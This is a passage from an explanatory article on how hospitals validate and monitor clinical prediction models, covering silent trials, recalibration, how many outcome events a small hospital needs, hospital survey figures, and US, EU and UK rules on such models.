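The hospital runs the model on a year or two of its own records and compares the predicted risks with what happened. This can show that the model ranks local patients badly, or that its predicted risks are too high because the outcome is rarer at that hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models for diagnosing ovarian cancer that were tested at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at cancer centres and in 10% at the other centres. All the models ranked patients better at the cancer centres.

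A model's AUROC depends partly on the patients it is tested on, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in their original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the original and new patients.

A model can reach a high AUROC partly by relying on hospital routine. One network detected hip fractures on held-out X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it was 0.52, so the network's scores added almost nothing to what those details already revealed about fractures. A hospital can run a matched comparison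 on its own records, but this would not distinguish Model A from Model B at the training hospital, because they agree on every patient there.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians don't see the predictions. The hospital stores them and later compares them with the outcomes. Because the model runs on the live data feed, the trial can expose faults that don't show up in a tidy file of past records, such as test results that arrive too late or in an unexpected format.

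*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a fault in a neural network at a children's hospital in Toronto. The network uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to estimate the chance that a blockage will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in a silent trial covering 523 kidney observations from 150 patients. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney in the trial.

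The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the network the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the network with these scans included, and its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

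Kwong and colleagues did not report comparing copies of the model that differed only in their random seed, so we cannot tell from their trial whether the fault came from underspecification or structural mismatch. Either way, the hospital found it before any clinician relied on the predictions.

### A local threshold and recalibration

Even after the format was fixed, the threshold was wrong for the new patients. Kwong and colleagues had set it to catch about 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. In the first silent trial, it caught 98–99% of them but also flagged 68–74% of those that did not need surgery. A hospital can find a better threshold by using its own silent-trial data to compare how many cases each threshold would catch and how many alerts staff would have to handle.

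Recalibration changes a model's predicted risks. This is sometimes necessary, as with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. By 2011 the model's average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. Dividing every patient's predicted odds of death by three would bring the average close to the observed rate and lower a predicted risk of 10% to about 3.6%.

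Recalibration can correct some of the errors that underspecification causes. At the hypothetical hospital that gives everyone an evening blood test, the model that weighted creatinine and the evening test equally still ranked patients correctly, so adjusting the level and spread of its predictions would fully correct them. For Model B, recalibration would only lower every patient's predicted risk from 20% to 3.8%, which is correct on average but useless for deciding whom to treat.

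### Launch and monitoring

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) points out that teams differ in how they interpret and act on the same output. A hospital that launches in a few wards first can measure the workload and see whether treatment changes. If it randomizes the order in which wards start, it can also compare patients in wards with and without alerts over the same months.

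Monitoring is meant to catch changes after a model's launch. In 2001 EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. This error grew over time, so recalibrating the model once in 2001 would not have been enough for 2011. Its AUROC showed no steady decline in those years, so a hospital monitoring only that measure would have missed the growing error.

Kidney-injury models built on US veterans' records from 2003 drifted in a similar way. Through 2012 their AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all did this, which suggests structural mismatch. The share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, a change that no model could have learned from the 2003 data.

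A model is harder to monitor when it leads to effective treatment. Suppose a model correctly flags 1,000 patients as having a 20% risk without treatment, and treatment prevents a quarter of the 200 expected cases. The hospital then sees 150 cases and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. If it recalibrates the predictions to 15%, some of these patients may fall below the threshold for treatment and lose its protection. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention, so the hospital cannot tell from outcome data alone whether the gap comes from the model or the treatment.

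### How many events a small hospital needs

The precision of a local test depends mainly on the number of patients who have the outcome (events). Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. By a rough calculation, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.80 is about 0.27/√events when the outcome is fairly rare. The relative standard error of the event count, which limits how precisely calibration can be checked, is about 1/√events.

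The table applies this to a hypothetical hospital with 2,000 relevant stays a year, 5% of which end in the outcome. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Events | Time to collect them | Margin for an AUROC of 0.80 | Margin for observed relative to predicted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2–3 months | ±0.12 | ±43% |
| 50 | 6 months | ±0.07 | ±27% |
| 100 | 1 year | ±0.05 | ±19% |
| 200 | 2 years | ±0.04 | ±14% |

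About 100 events is a reasonable minimum for this hospital. With that many, it could detect a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.65, but not a fall from 0.80 to 0.76. Twenty events can still reveal gross faults, as in the network that flagged every kidney or a model that predicts 40 cases when 20 occur. To check men and women separately, the hospital would need about 100 events in each group. For an outcome that affects 1% of stays, collecting even the first 100 events would take five years.

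A silent run at one hospital may include few cases of a less common outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions. That is plenty for checking predictions of length of stay, because every admission has one, but a complication affecting 5% of admissions would have occurred only about 50 times.

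A small hospital can reach 100 events sooner by pooling results with similar hospitals or by using several years of past records, though some of those records will reflect outdated practice. It should keep the records it used. When the vendor releases an update, the hospital can then run the new version on the same patients, without waiting another year, and list those who gained or lost an alert.

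That comparison matters because a local test covers only the version tested. If the hospital that gives everyone an evening test happens to buy Model A, the model passes every check described here. The hospital still wouldn't know how Model B would behave, and next year's update could be Model B. A hospital could learn more by asking the vendor for several equally accurate versions and running them all silently on the same patients.

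### Should local validation replace external validation?

Youssef and colleagues argue that every hospital should test a model before deployment and repeat the test at intervals, a routine borrowed from how software companies maintain machine learning systems. If performance slips, the developer would retrain or fine-tune the local version. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model, and companies then sell the model across many regions. The argument for local testing is strongest for models that use operational signals. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible, given the differences in patients and care.

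Van Calster and colleagues start from much the same facts. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so one good external result cannot validate a model permanently. They also recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model. But they want more external validation, at many sites, to show how widely performance varies. They question journals' demands for "an external validation" of every new model, partly because researchers may report whichever single result looks best.

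Researchers tested a model that predicts death from covid-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, and in a new place it could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87. The number of deaths there could range from a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it. The AUROC range is about as wide as the margin of uncertainty from a local test with only 20 deaths. The next hospital could therefore learn roughly as much about its own AUROC from two or three months of its own data as from the 24 external studies.

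This supports Youssef and colleagues on the need for local tests, but it does not support dropping external ones. A hospital can consult external results before it pays for the model, and they may be the only evidence available to a hospital with very few events. The spread of those results also helps a hospital decide how thorough its local check should be. If the AUROC had varied only from 0.75 to 0.79 across 24 places, a small hospital could reasonably have relied on a much lighter local check.

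Local retraining is the other half of the proposal by Youssef and colleagues, who say that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. But they do not discuss two drawbacks. Predictions for individuals are least stable when developers have few patients, and each locally tuned version is a new model that no other hospital has tested.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. When a hospital tests a finished model from elsewhere, the developer would call the test external validation and the hospital would call it local validation. Collins and colleagues likewise stress performance in the populations and settings the model is intended for. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), who defend external validation, want it combined with robustness checks to better estimate performance across varied settings. It is still disputed whether a few successful tests elsewhere can justify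 using a model at a hospital that has not tested it, but Youssef, Van Calster and their colleagues agree that they cannot.

### How many hospitals check

In a 2025 analysis in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues used a national survey to study how US hospitals evaluate their predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

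According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used a health record vendor's. The hospitals using vendor models were therefore less likely to test them, even though they knew less about how the models were made. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were also more likely to test their models.

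Later figures look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 82% assessed accuracy in 2024, 74% assessed bias and 79% monitored models after launch. Four-fifths of hospitals used models from their electronic health record vendor.

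The increase from 61% to 82% is an unreliable measure of progress because the two figures count different things. The lower figure counts hospitals that tested models on their own data, while the higher one covers evaluation more broadly and includes hospitals that checked only some of their models. Both figures are also self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes after a brief look at an AUROC based on 15 events. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks about AI again in its latest survey.

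Published silent trials are rare. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found in the same patients. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, leads a project to write some and told Adelaide University (*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026) that the trials should become mandatory. There is even less evidence on the later steps. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

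### US rules for hospital models

The main federal transparency rule for these models is about to end. Most US hospitals use record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). A rule that ONC finalised in late 2023 required developers of this software to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended use, the data behind it, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record software.

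In October 2026 ONC issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes both duties. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports ONC's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance was expensive, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. The department expects the whole rule, which also cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, to save $1.55 billion.

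Most of the public comments opposed removing the disclosures. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital committees that choose and oversee models, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good objection, because a committee needs to know which patients and hospitals supplied the training data before it can judge whether a vendor's validation applies to its own hospital. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

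However, the disclosures would not have revealed underspecification, because a vendor could complete all 31 items after training only one model.

The FDA reviews some of these tools as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision can be exempt if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. It loosened the guidance in January 2026, including for some software that offers a single recommendation. Many tools built into hospital records still do not go through device review.

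FDA authorisation is also limited evidence that a model helps patients. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices, in which 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials and three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

The FDA's policy on planned changes deals most directly with retraining. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a developer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, how the developer will retrain and test each new version, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application. Each version has to meet the performance criteria in the plan. But in the guidance, the FDA does not ask the developer to train several copies of the model and compare them.

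Since May 2025, the federal nondiscrimination rule has required hospitals themselves to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. A hospital might rely on a check of average performance in each group, but that check has the same limitation here as in the tests of the revised Epic model.

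In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on AI. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, find out whether the tests covered patients like their own, monitor the tool after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary. It covers several of the steps described above but does not recommend comparing retrained versions of a tool.

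### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment under EU device law. This category will include many clinical prediction models. Developers will have to manage risks, document the model and show that it is accurate and robust, using data that reflect the setting where hospitals will use it. Hospitals will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

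Under the original text, these duties would start in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. As of December 2026, they do not yet apply. EU device law already requires developers to provide clinical evidence and to monitor their products after sale.

The Act's robustness requirement could cover underspecification, since a model that behaves well only with certain random seeds is hardly robust. Whether it does in practice will depend on the technical standards developers use to show compliance. The Act does not mention repeated training.

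In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates prediction software that qualifies as a medical device. In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 also requires health organisations to assess the risks of the software they deploy and document the argument that it is safe. Silent testing can supply evidence for this. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital trust that ran a chest X-ray tool without showing radiologists the results, then used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare the trust's DCB0160 safety case. The standard applies to the product the hospital installs, so it does not require evidence about other models the developer could have supplied.

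### Polygenic tests

Polygenic scores get weaker US oversight than medical devices do, because laboratories usually sell the scores as tests they design and run themselves. The FDA had long claimed authority over such tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for them over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, holding that a laboratory's testing service is not a medical device. The FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

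These laboratories must still follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a federal law on the quality of laboratory work. Inspectors check, for example, that a laboratory reads DNA variants correctly. The law does not require the laboratory to show that a score built from those variants predicts disease. Some states, notably New York, review tests more closely.

Hospitals can do little to fill this gap alone. In a silent trial of a sepsis model, outcomes are known within days, but a coronary score may take ten years to check. A clinic can still compare several scores immediately by calculating them for the same patients and counting how many patients change risk group. No federal rule requires laboratories to make this comparison, so two laboratories can read a woman's DNA correctly, comply with the law and still give her opposite results.
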